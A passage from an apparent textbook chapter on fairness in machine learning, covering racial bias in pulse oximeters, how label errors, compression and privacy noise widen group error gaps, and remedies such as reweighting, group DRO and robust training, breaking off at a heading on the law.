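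Michael Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with samples of arterial blood, which give the true saturation. They studied two sets of seriously ill adults and used the race in the medical record as a proxy for skin colour, as *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* explains. They counted cases in which the oximeter showed 92% to 96% but the true saturation was below 88%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports that this happened in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. It warns that a hospital may send home a Black patient who has a reading of 92% but needs oxygen.

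Later studies found errors in the same direction in other patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rate of hidden low oxygen was 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. The rate was two-thirds higher for Black children even though the average error differed by less than one point: the device overestimated oxygen by 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in white children. A study of American veterans, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, extended the finding to general wards. It also mentions a study of 19 Black adults that found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but a study that small could easily miss a difference.

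The evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. *Analysis of Discrepancies* covered 87,971 patients in five databases and found that hidden low oxygen was associated with organ failure and death. A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in white patients, with Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients probably in between. It judged the evidence on differences in outcomes insufficient for a firm conclusion. These studies depend on arterial samples, which doctors take mostly from sicker patients, so the rates may not apply to people who use an oximeter at home.

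Oximeter readings go into health records, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) points out that developers increasingly build AI models from those records. Suppose a hospital's warning system alerts staff when a patient's oximeter reading falls below 92%. Two patients both have a true saturation of 89%, but the oximeter shows 91% for one and 93% for the other. The system alerts staff only about the first. An engineer inspecting the program would find no fault, because it applies the same rule to both patients.

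Whether training can correct the error depends on the label. If developers train a model to predict which patients received oxygen, the label has the same bias as the input, because nurses give oxygen based on the reading. An audit that compares predictions with those labels will find little or no gap. If the label is an arterial measurement or a death, the model can learn that a reading of 93% is more worrying in some patients than in others, provided it has an input that distinguishes them. Race is a poor input because skin tone varies widely among people of the same race. Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not be enough either, because the veterans study found that those readings were less consistent as well as too high.

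A more accurate oximeter would remove the error at its source. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* (2026) notes that the bias has prompted regulators to reconsider how they assess the devices. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers test medical oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. In its 2013 guidance, the agency had asked for at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. A test with only two dark-skinned people could hardly have detected the difference that Sjoding and colleagues reported. New devices will not correct the readings already in hospital records, so models trained on those records can carry the old error for years.

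### Which harm each failure does

As with the misheard word, the kind of harm depends on what a hospital does with the result.

| System | Quality-of-service harm | Allocation harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost algorithm | Little, since patients don't use it themselves | Loss of a place in the care programme |
| Model that picks people to test | Little, for the same reason | Loss of a blood test |
| X-ray model | A less reliable reading | A later appointment, if the model orders the queue |
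| Genetic score | A less informative estimate of risk | Loss of early screening, if a clinic selects people by score |
| Pulse oximeter | A reading that is too high | Loss of oxygen or a hospital bed, if the reading decides |

The cost algorithm is the clearest example of an allocation harm. Patients who lost a place had no reason to suspect it, and they could not try another product. Quality-of-service harm is clearest with the pulse oximeter, which works less well for some people even before anyone makes a decision based on its reading. A doctor who doubts the reading can check it with an arterial sample, but a program that discharges or ranks patients by the reading alone leaves no opportunity for that check.

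The two harms also differ in whether the remedy takes something away from other patients. A more accurate oximeter takes nothing from patients whose readings were already right. In a care programme with 1,000 places, however, changing the label from cost to chronic conditions would raise the number of Black patients from 141 to 267, and 126 other patients would lose their places, if the shares among the highest-scoring patients in Obermeyer's experiment held. The patients who gained places would be sicker on average than those who lost them, which is a good reason to make the change, but the health system would still have to decide whether to add places or turn those 126 people away.

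## Tracing the cause of a gap

Each cause of a gap needs a different remedy. Changing the label from cost to illness removed much of the gap in the care programme, but it would not help a speech recogniser trained on too little of a dialect. An auditor who has ruled out chance and looked at case mix can work through the remaining causes in the order below, which starts with the checks that are easy or could invalidate later ones.

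| Question | Test | Repair if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Are the labels wrong more often for one group? | Label a sample again | Correct the labels, or predict something else |
| Did a late engineering step widen the gap? | Compare the model with and without that step | Change or drop the step |
| Has the model seen too few cases from the group? | Train on growing amounts of data and plot the error | Collect more cases from the group |
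| Is the model too simple to fit the group? | Try a more flexible model on the same data | Change the model |
| Do the features predict poorly for the group? | See how much error is left | Record new features |

Several causes can operate at once, so an early "yes" is no reason to stop.

### Checking the labels

Auditors count errors by comparing a model's answers with the test labels, so wrong labels distort every later test. Suppose a model is truly wrong about 5% of the people in each of two groups. The labels are all correct for group A, but 10% of them are wrong for group B. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, and e is the true error rate and q the share of wrong labels, then

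measured error = e × (1 − q) + q × (1 − e)

For B this is 14%, so the audit shows a 9-point gap that does not exist. Wrong labels can also hide a real gap if the model copies them, as when an X-ray model misses the same illness that the radiologists missed.

The most direct check is to relabel a random sample from each group. The sample has to include cases where the model agreed with the old label, because any mistakes the model copied from the labels will be among them. The new annotators should see neither the old label nor the model's answer, and for speech they should understand the dialect. With 300 cases per group, an auditor can estimate a label error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 percentage points and recalculate the model's error against the new labels.

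But careful annotators can't fix a label that records the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness. To detect this problem, the auditor needs an outcome closer to the truth for at least some people, such as a blood test result instead of a recorded diagnosis. If members of two groups have the same score but differ in the closer outcome, the label is suspect.

When neither check is practical, the auditor can still work out how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the gap. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. That range is realistic, since they cite a check of 1,000 examples from a Google dataset of emotions in text, in which 30% of the labels were wrong. In an income-prediction task, reversing 10% of the test labels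 changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest in all six tasks, though part of that difference may be chance, which affects small groups more.

Reversing training labels did more damage, and reversing 5% of them noticeably changed the results for small groups. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but they did not protect a smaller group that made up 30% of the data. Real mistakes are rarely random, so an auditor should reverse labels in the group and direction in which mistakes seem likely, for example by changing some "healthy" labels to "ill" where doctors miss diagnoses.

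Adebayo and colleagues also rank training cases by how much changing each case's label would affect a group's results. This ranking was 10% to 40% better at finding labels worth correcting than methods based only on the model's loss. A developer with money for a few hundred corrections could start with the highest-ranked cases.

### Compression

Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. Pruning deletes some of its parameters, quantization stores them with fewer digits, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the large one. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that pruned networks could match the originals' average accuracy and still classify a small subset of images differently.

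Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then asked which people were affected. They trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Deleting 95% of the parameters reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed unevenly:

| | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.4%, 3.0% | 7.2%, 8.9% |
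| False positive rate | 0.9%, 1.4% | 4.1%, 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 62.7%, 67.9% | 19.1%, 26.8% |

In the best-known result, the false positive rate rose by half for men and by only 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues connect this with the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. But the increase for men was only half a percentage point, because their rate started very low. Women's false negative rate rose more than men's, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both. The result by age is clearer, as total errors rose by 36% for older faces and 21% for younger ones.

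The same experiment suggests a check for auditors who don't know which group each person belongs to. They can list the cases where the model's answer changes after compression and have a person look through them. In the blond-hair task, rare kinds of face were overrepresented on that list.

Two studies from September 2026 looked for the effect in speech recognition, using the same set of recordings. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a system that processes sound, two at a time, and retrained the part that connects it to a language model:

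| Layers removed, out of 32 | Average word error rate | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% |

A developer who looked only at the average error would have released the version with two layers removed, although it was worse for the group that already had the most errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated significance from recordings rather than speakers, and the set has about 45 recordings per speaker. They also trained each version only once, so a rise of 0.9 points could be due to chance. With eight layers removed, the gap had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but errors had nearly doubled for both groups, so a developer watching the average would have had ample warning. In the two smaller systems, removing just the first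 two layers raised the average error by 10.8 and 2.3 points.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, report a more uneven effect. When they deleted half the parameters of OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the word error rate rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. Assuming each correction takes five seconds, the gap in correction time between the groups grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Differences in background noise did not explain it.

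Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, distillation narrowed gaps in 21 of 27 comparisons. Two methods of quantization, which stored parameters in four bits, harmed different groups. With one of them, the smallest Whisper model produced runaway, repetitive transcripts for 6.3% of recordings in a Yoruba accent, up from 1.2%. The largest model had no significant increase for any accent. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no significant gain in a language model's Norwegian performance when Norwegian text, rather than English, guided the quantization.

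Compressing a model can narrow its gap on one trait and widen it on another. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a distilled income-prediction model had a slightly smaller gap in error rates by sex than the original, but the gap by race grew from 43 to 49 points. Some of the racial groups may have had as few as 20 test cases, so the increase by race could easily be due to chance. Auditors therefore need to test the version that users will get, because they can't infer its gaps from the type of compression.

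### Noise that protects privacy

A model can reveal facts about the people in its training data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. The usual method calculates how each training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

Both steps tend to reduce accuracy more for small groups. A model makes larger mistakes on unfamiliar examples, so these examples produce larger changes to the model, which the limit cuts more. Because there are fewer such examples, their combined effect is also harder to distinguish from the noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits, after reducing the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Early in training without any limit,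 the average change for the 8s had a size of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. A limit of 1 would cut changes that large to a twelfth and about a third of their size, respectively.

Privacy protection reduced the share of 8s the model recognised from 97% to 77%, and the share of 2s from 99% to 98%. Limiting the changes without adding noise gave 93% for the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining the two steps. Accuracy also fell more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in standard English. The tweet experiment was rather artificial, because the researchers had added a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets to make the task easier.

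Later researchers disagreed about whether choosing training settings carefully could prevent the effect. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that it arises mainly when developers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for a model without privacy protection. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets. With reused settings, privacy protection widened the accuracy gap on four of them. Choosing new settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the harm completely on only one.

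The count of four out of six can mislead, because two of the six datasets don't compare demographic groups. One compares people with and without glasses, and the other compares digits. The accuracy gap widened on two of the four datasets that compare people by sex or by difficulty seeing. The result also depended on the measure used, since on one income dataset the gap in accuracy grew but the gap in ranking quality did not.

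A gap can also shrink because accuracy falls for everybody. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that privacy noise improved some fairness measures in this way, while pushing some subgroups' accuracy below 5%. An auditor should therefore compare both the gap and each group's error with and without the noise. If the noise is causing the problem, more data may help, because *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites a proof that the noise's effect on a gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases.

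### Three parts of a group's error

If the labels are sound and the gap was there before any compression or added noise, the cause lies in the data, the model or the features. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these by imagining that a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. For squared error, a group's average error is then

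group error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the available features. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, and no model can tell them apart.
- Bias is how far the typical trained model is from that best prediction. It is high when the model is too simple to fit the group.
- Variance is how much the trained models differ from the typical one. It is high when each sample contains too few cases to settle the answer.

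Bias here is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula needs two adjustments:

error = (2s − 1) × noise + bias ± variance

Here s is the share of trained models that give the best answer. The variance is added if most of them give it and subtracted if most do not. Suppose 70% of the patients with certain symptoms are ill. The best answer is "ill", and the noise is 30%. If 80% of the trained models say "ill", the bias is zero, the variance is 20%, and the error is 0.6 × 30% + 20% = 38%. The noise adds less than 30% because a model that departs from the best answer is sometimes right by luck. If only 40% of the models say "ill", the typical answer is wrong, so the bias is 100%. The variance of 40% now reduces the error, because the models that disagree with the majority give the better answer. The total is −0.2 × 30% + 100% − 40% = 54%.

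The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise, and these differences can cancel out. Suppose the model has no bias for either group, but one group has 10% noise and 2% variance while the other has 4% noise and 8% variance. Under squared loss, both have 12% error. Collecting much more data for both groups would nearly eliminate the variance and open a gap of nearly 6 points. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their errors unless the developer adds information or makes predictions worse for somebody.

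The researchers tried this analysis on census records of 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Among people who earned less, it wrongly predicted that 3.3% of the women and 11.1% of the men earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extending the trend to unlimited data, the researchers estimated that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. By these estimates, more data would remove about a third of the first gap and none of the second. The figures are rough, since the margin of error on women's false negative rate alone was more than 6 points.

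### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as the training data grows. To draw one, a developer trains the model on random subsets of the existing data, several of each size, and tests every version on the same held-out people.

Suppose a group's error is 20% with 1,000 training cases and 14% with 4,000. If the part that data can reduce shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, then four times as many cases halve it. The fall of 6 points is half of the reducible part, which was therefore 12 points at the start. The other 8 points are a floor:

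error = 8% + 12% × √(1,000 / n)

With 16,000 cases the error would be 11%, and with 64,000 it would be 9.5%. No amount of data would bring it below 8%, so if the other group's error is 5%, more data alone cannot close the gap.

All of this depends on the square root, which two measurements cannot confirm. Real curves fall at different speeds, as Rolf and colleagues found. The same two measurements fit all of these curves:

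| The reducible part shrinks with | Predicted error at 16,000 cases | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth root of n | 9.8% | About 0% |
| The square root of n | 11% | 8% |
| n itself | 12.5% | 12% |

The curves predict fairly similar error for 16,000 cases, but their floors are far apart. Under the fourth-root curve, about 195,000 cases would bring the group's error down to 5%. A learning curve is therefore much better for deciding whether to pay for the next batch of data than for proving that more data can never be enough. A developer should measure error for at least four or five training-set sizes and see which curve fits.

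Measurement errors also have a large effect. In the square-root case, the floor is twice the second measurement minus the first. If the test set has 500 people from the group, the figure of 14% has a margin of about 3 points, which alone can move the floor by about 6. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are hard to estimate, and one of their experiments shows why. They predicted star ratings from the text of book reviews, with a squared error of 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. Their fitted floors were about 0.001 for both, which would mean that a model could predict ratings almost perfectly from the text. A direct test was more convincing. As they added reviews of women's books and kept the number for men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell below the error for men's.

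The curve is also reliable only if new cases resemble the old ones. For example, another thousand recordings of the same ten speakers would add little. Fallah and colleagues show that more data can even raise a group's error if a small sample had, by chance, tilted the shared model in the group's favour.

A floor can come from bias, noise or wrong test labels. If 8% of a group's test labels are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to have 8% error, so the label check comes first. To tell bias from noise, the developer can train a more flexible model on the same features. The noise stays the same, so if the floor falls, the first model was too simple. Training a separate model for each group is a less reliable test. When Chen and colleagues tried it, both groups' errors rose, because each model had less data to learn from.

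If no model gets the group's error any lower, the model probably needs better features for that group. Finding where the gap is largest can suggest which ones. Among managers in the census data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other jobs, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. "Manager" may cover a wider range of jobs for women, so recording more precise job titles could help.

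In a second example, the researchers used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die in hospital. For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curve suggested that data on more patients would not help. The researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The 12% was for Hispanic cancer patients, and the data included only 832 Hispanic patients across all illnesses, so the true range may be narrower.

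### Is it the data or the model?

In June 2020, software for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts the argument that followed on Twitter between Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that if the developers had trained the same system on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African.

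Sara Hooker, who led the early compression experiments, disputes this view in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (*Patterns*, 2021). Hooker argues that a model can amplify the bias in its data, and that better design may be less work than collecting data on everyone. To repair the data, developers need to know in advance which traits matter and have them on record for every case. Hooker identifies training length and privacy protection as design choices that can affect small groups.

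Chen and colleagues made the best case for collecting more data, showing that more cases or features can narrow a gap without making predictions worse for anyone. Three years later, Chi and colleagues replied that in fields such as education and self-driving cars, collecting more data may be too slow, too expensive or impossible, and proposed changing the training method instead.

In the compression and privacy experiments, the gap changed while the data stayed the same, so a model doesn't only reflect its data. But the experiments don't show that data matters less. Privacy noise hurt accuracy on the digit 8 largely because the researchers had removed more than 90% of its examples. And the speech system already had a gap of 13.5 points before researchers removed any of its layers. Most gaps depend on both data and design, so there is often no single real cause. A developer can vary the data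 and the model separately to find which change would narrow the gap with the fewest drawbacks.

The dispute is also about responsibility. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that blaming data, or the people who label it, lets everyone else involved in deploying a system avoid accountability. Stinson argues that tracing a gap to the dataset doesn't establish whether the people who collected the data were careless, and adds that bias can also enter when people choose the problem or use the system.

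One of Stinson's examples involves no training data. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The names were correct, so there was no data to repair, but the boards could have avoided the disparity by assigning pupils at random.

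## Reducing the gap

A team that has traced a gap to its cause can change the data, the training or the finished model's answers. These remedies are simple to compare in the example of the college that predicts readiness from a test score. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants. Applicants in group A are ready if they score at least 50, and those in group B if they score at least 60. Training the model for low average error puts the cutoff for both groups at 50.

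| Remedy | Cutoff | Error rate for A | Error rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| Record which version of the test each applicant sat | 50 and 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Collect more data on B but keep its weight at a tenth | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| Count each member of B eight times | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| Count each member of B ten times | 60 | 10% | 0% |
| Minimise worst-group error | 55 | 5% | 5% |
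| Put more weight on high-loss cases, whatever their group | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| Set a separate cutoff for each group | 50 and 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Interview everyone who scores between 50 and 60 | None in that range | 0%, if interviewers judge correctly | 0%, if interviewers judge correctly |

### Better labels and features

Labels and features come first because improving them can help one group without hurting another. If the college records which version of the test each person took, both groups' errors disappear. The college doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity, and the test version is usually easier to collect, and to justify collecting, than a demographic trait. Similarly, retraining the care programme's algorithm on chronic conditions instead of cost did not require giving it patients' race.

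The cost of adding a feature varies. A college can add a question to its application form for almost nothing, but a better blood test costs money for every patient. Old records will lack the new feature, so the team may have to wait for new cases before retraining. The remedy fails when the feature is only a weak clue to what differs between the groups, as with the postcodes that also covered a tenth of group A.

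To correct labels, the team has to know who belongs to each group, at least in the sample it rechecks. If the annotators repeat the original mistakes, the errors remain, and the team may wrongly conclude that the labels were sound.

### More data from the badly served group

More examples help when the model has too few to learn a group's pattern. But they don't change the college's cutoff if it weights the data to match its applicants. If it collects another 10,000 records from B and skips the weighting, B outnumbers A in the training data and the cutoff jumps to 60. The college could have made the same change by giving more weight to the B records it already had.

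To collect data on a small group, a team has to know where to find the group's members, and each additional person may cost more to recruit than the last. Discarding data sometimes does more good. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) used the same celebrity photographs as the compression experiments. In the training images, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can use signs of a person's sex to predict their hair colour. The researchers cut every combination of sex and hair colour down to the size of the smallest, 1,387 blond men, which left about 3% of the images.

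Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6% after the training data was cut, though results varied by two to four points between runs. In this line of research, a "group" combines a trait with the correct answer, so accuracy for blond men is 100% minus men's false negative rate. The cut helped because a person's sex no longer predicted their hair colour, and the network had to rely on the hair itself. A larger collection with the original proportions would have kept sex as a misleading clue.

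### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each person's loss by a number that depends on their group. A developer can get much the same effect by drawing members of the small group more often during training. Either way, the developer needs to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, but the finished model doesn't use that information.

In the college example, group A has nine times as many applicants as group B, so the cutoff stays at 50 as long as each member of B counts less than nine times as much as a member of A. Above that weight, the cutoff jumps to 60, and all the errors are in group A. At a weight of exactly nine, every cutoff from 50 to 60 ties, so 55 is among the best answers, but training doesn't favor it over the others.

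Weighting a group more heavily changes the model more gradually when the loss is smooth. With the factory dial and its squared loss, counting each member of B three times moves the setting from −0.8 to −0.5, and counting each one nine times moves it to 0. Most real classifiers train on a smooth loss instead of a count of errors, so they tend to respond gradually too. But a large weight also magnifies labeling mistakes, because counting each member of B ten times means counting each wrong label in B ten times.

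### Training for the worst group

Instead of guessing a weight, a developer can tell the algorithm to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This is the idea of group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks. Where average-error training minimises a weighted sum of the groups' risks, group DRO looks for the model that minimises

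max(R_A, R_B, …)

The algorithm gives each group a weight q, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts the weights and the model in turn. For each training example from group g, it takes these steps:

1. Multiply q_g by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
2. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

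Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After one example from each, the second group's weight is 0.52. If the losses didn't change, it would reach 0.69 after ten examples from each and 0.92 after thirty. In practice, the model improves on that group as its weight grows, and if the other group's loss becomes higher, the weights move back. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at each step, was unstable. Their algorithm adds less than 5% to the training time.

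A cutoff of 55 gives the college the lowest possible worst-group error, 5%. Among 1,000 applicants, the college makes 10 mistakes with the original cutoff, all of them admissions of unready members of B. With the new cutoff it makes 50 mistakes, admitting five unready members of B and turning away 45 ready members of A. The two groups now have equal error rates, but the refusals are an allocation harm to A that the college did to nobody before. A team should therefore apply group DRO to the kind of error that matters, such as wrong refusals, rather than to errors in general.

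#### Why large networks need a restraint

A large network can fit every training example, including those of the smallest group. Its training loss is then close to zero for every group, so it hardly matters whether training minimises the average loss or the maximum group loss. But the network may have memorised the few blond men in its training set without learning to recognise others. Regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, keeps the network from fitting every group almost perfectly, so the choice of loss affects which groups it fits well. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms, a penalty on large parameters and stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy for hair colour, on the training images and then on new ones.

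| | Average-error training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 99.9%, 41.1% | 100%, 41.1% |
| Penalty 1,000 times the usual size | 40.4%, 37.8% | 93.4%, 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 14.2%, 25.0% | 85.1%, 88.3% |

With the usual settings, group DRO does no better than training to minimise average error. With stronger regularisation, average-error training becomes inaccurate on the smallest group, while group DRO stays accurate on it but loses two or three points of average accuracy. On a language task, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

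Accuracy still drops more for small groups than for large ones between the training data and new cases. One way to correct for this is to add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of its training examples and C is a setting that the developer chooses. In a test on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group was 56 waterbirds on land. Setting C to 2 added 0.27 to that group's loss and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C at 4, the correction was too large and the larger groups did worse.

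Group DRO also fails when one group's errors are unavoidable. If a rash is hard to see in photographs of one group, that group will have the highest loss whatever the model does. The algorithm will keep adding weight to that group, and its objective will not reward better predictions for anyone else. The choice of groups matters too. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a comparison on image data, found that group DRO did poorly on a dataset with several misleading clues present at once.

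#### How simple balancing compares

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with sampling training examples equally from every group. Equal sampling came close on the two image tasks, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% for birds and 83.3% against 88.9% for hair. On the language task, where the model decided whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. The model seems to have fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

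Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison on those three tasks and on detecting toxic comments, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four tasks | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average-error training | 73.5% | 39 |
| Draw equally from every group | 78.4% | 33 |
| Cut every group to the smallest | 78.8% | 5 |
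| Group DRO | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the language task. On the other three tasks, cutting the groups to equal size did slightly better on average and was much faster, so a team with limited time could reasonably try that first.

In both studies, the researchers used group labels again to choose the best version of each model. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points to about 66%, well below what ordinary training achieved when the version was chosen by worst-group accuracy. So a team that can get group labels for only a few thousand people should use them in the data for comparing models. Training settings also affect worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training got 47.8% for its worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' hair experiment and 79.7% in the later one, so poor tuning of the baseline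 may account for much of a new method's apparent advantage.

Chi and colleagues offer another training method for fields where more data is hard to get. They train a second network to predict a person's group from the model's internal representation and the true outcome, and they train the model to predict outcomes well while making the second network fail. The method needs group labels only during training. In tests on five datasets, it narrowed gaps while keeping the models' predictive power. But it addresses only differences between groups in the predictions for people with the same outcome, so it may leave a gap if outcomes are distributed differently across groups.

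### When nobody knows the groups

Many services hold no demographic data. Hashimoto and colleagues designed a version of robust training for them, as a remedy for the loop in which badly served users leave. It protects against every possible group above a chosen size by minimising

C × √(average of (loss − η)², counting only losses above η) + η

Here η is a loss level, not the step size in group DRO. The developer picks the smallest share of users to protect, which determines C, and either tunes η or lets the algorithm find it. Cases with a loss below η have no influence on the model. Above η, a case's influence is proportional to how far its loss exceeds η, so if η is 1, a case with a loss of 3 has four times the influence of one with a loss of 1.5.

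If a small group has unusually high losses, the method finds it without a group label. On a problem like the factory dial, with groups of 90% and 10% and plain distance as the loss, training on average error sets the dial at −1, while this method sets it close to 0. In the simulation with departing users, accuracy stayed at 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the users.

The method can't help the college, however. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, an error in B is indistinguishable from an error in A, and a cutoff of 50 again gives the lowest robust loss. The method helps only if the loss measures how far off a prediction was, and if losses differ more between groups than within them.

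#### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple models on 366,361 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, with the share in African-American English set at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%. For each mix, they produced one model by average-error training and one by robust training. They paid 1,000 crowdworkers to retype ten tweets each using one of the ten models. Half the workers received tweets in African-American English and half received tweets in standard English. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

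The researchers fed these answers into their model of how users come and go. Robust training raised the dialect group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the standard English group. Workers' comments suggested that they valued a completed slang word more than a completed common one, a preference the training loss did not include.

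The result is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect. The workers copied tweets they were given and did not necessarily speak the dialect. People who say they would stay may also still leave. The models predicted each word from the one before it, so the gain may be a different size in modern systems.

#### When the high loss comes from bad labels

A wrong label also produces a high loss, because a good model's prediction will differ from it. Suppose η is 0.5, a hundred members of a badly served group have a loss of 1 each, and 20 other cases have wrong labels and a loss of 3 each. The group's total weight is 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50, and the mislabeled cases' total weight is 20 × (3 − 0.5) = 50, so training puts as much weight on reproducing the wrong labels as on serving the group. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by adding bad data that resembles a minority.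 They also call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the cases it protects may not match the groups with a history of unfair treatment.

Other methods that don't use group labels have the same weakness and often gain little. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model briefly, then trains again with extra copies of the cases it got wrong. It averaged 74.1% across Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' four tasks, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for drawing training cases equally from each answer, such as blond and not blond.

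### Separate models and thresholds

A team that knows each person's group when it makes a prediction can use a separate model or threshold for each group. Setting separate thresholds takes much less work than building separate models, and the single model still learns from everyone's data, unlike the separate models for the census records.

A common way to set thresholds is to adjust the model's answers until false positive and false negative rates match across groups. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that adjusting a finished model's answers usually narrowed the gap between groups more than adding constraints during training, though the constrained models could be more accurate. Matching error rates can be the wrong goal, as with the lung cancer cutoffs that would have denied scans to people likely to benefit.

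Separate thresholds are also hard to set when groups overlap. If the threshold is 0.3 for women and 0.5 for people over 60, the team has no obvious threshold for a woman of 65. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives a way to set thresholds in such cases, but the method requires scores that are accurate within every group.

#### What the law allows

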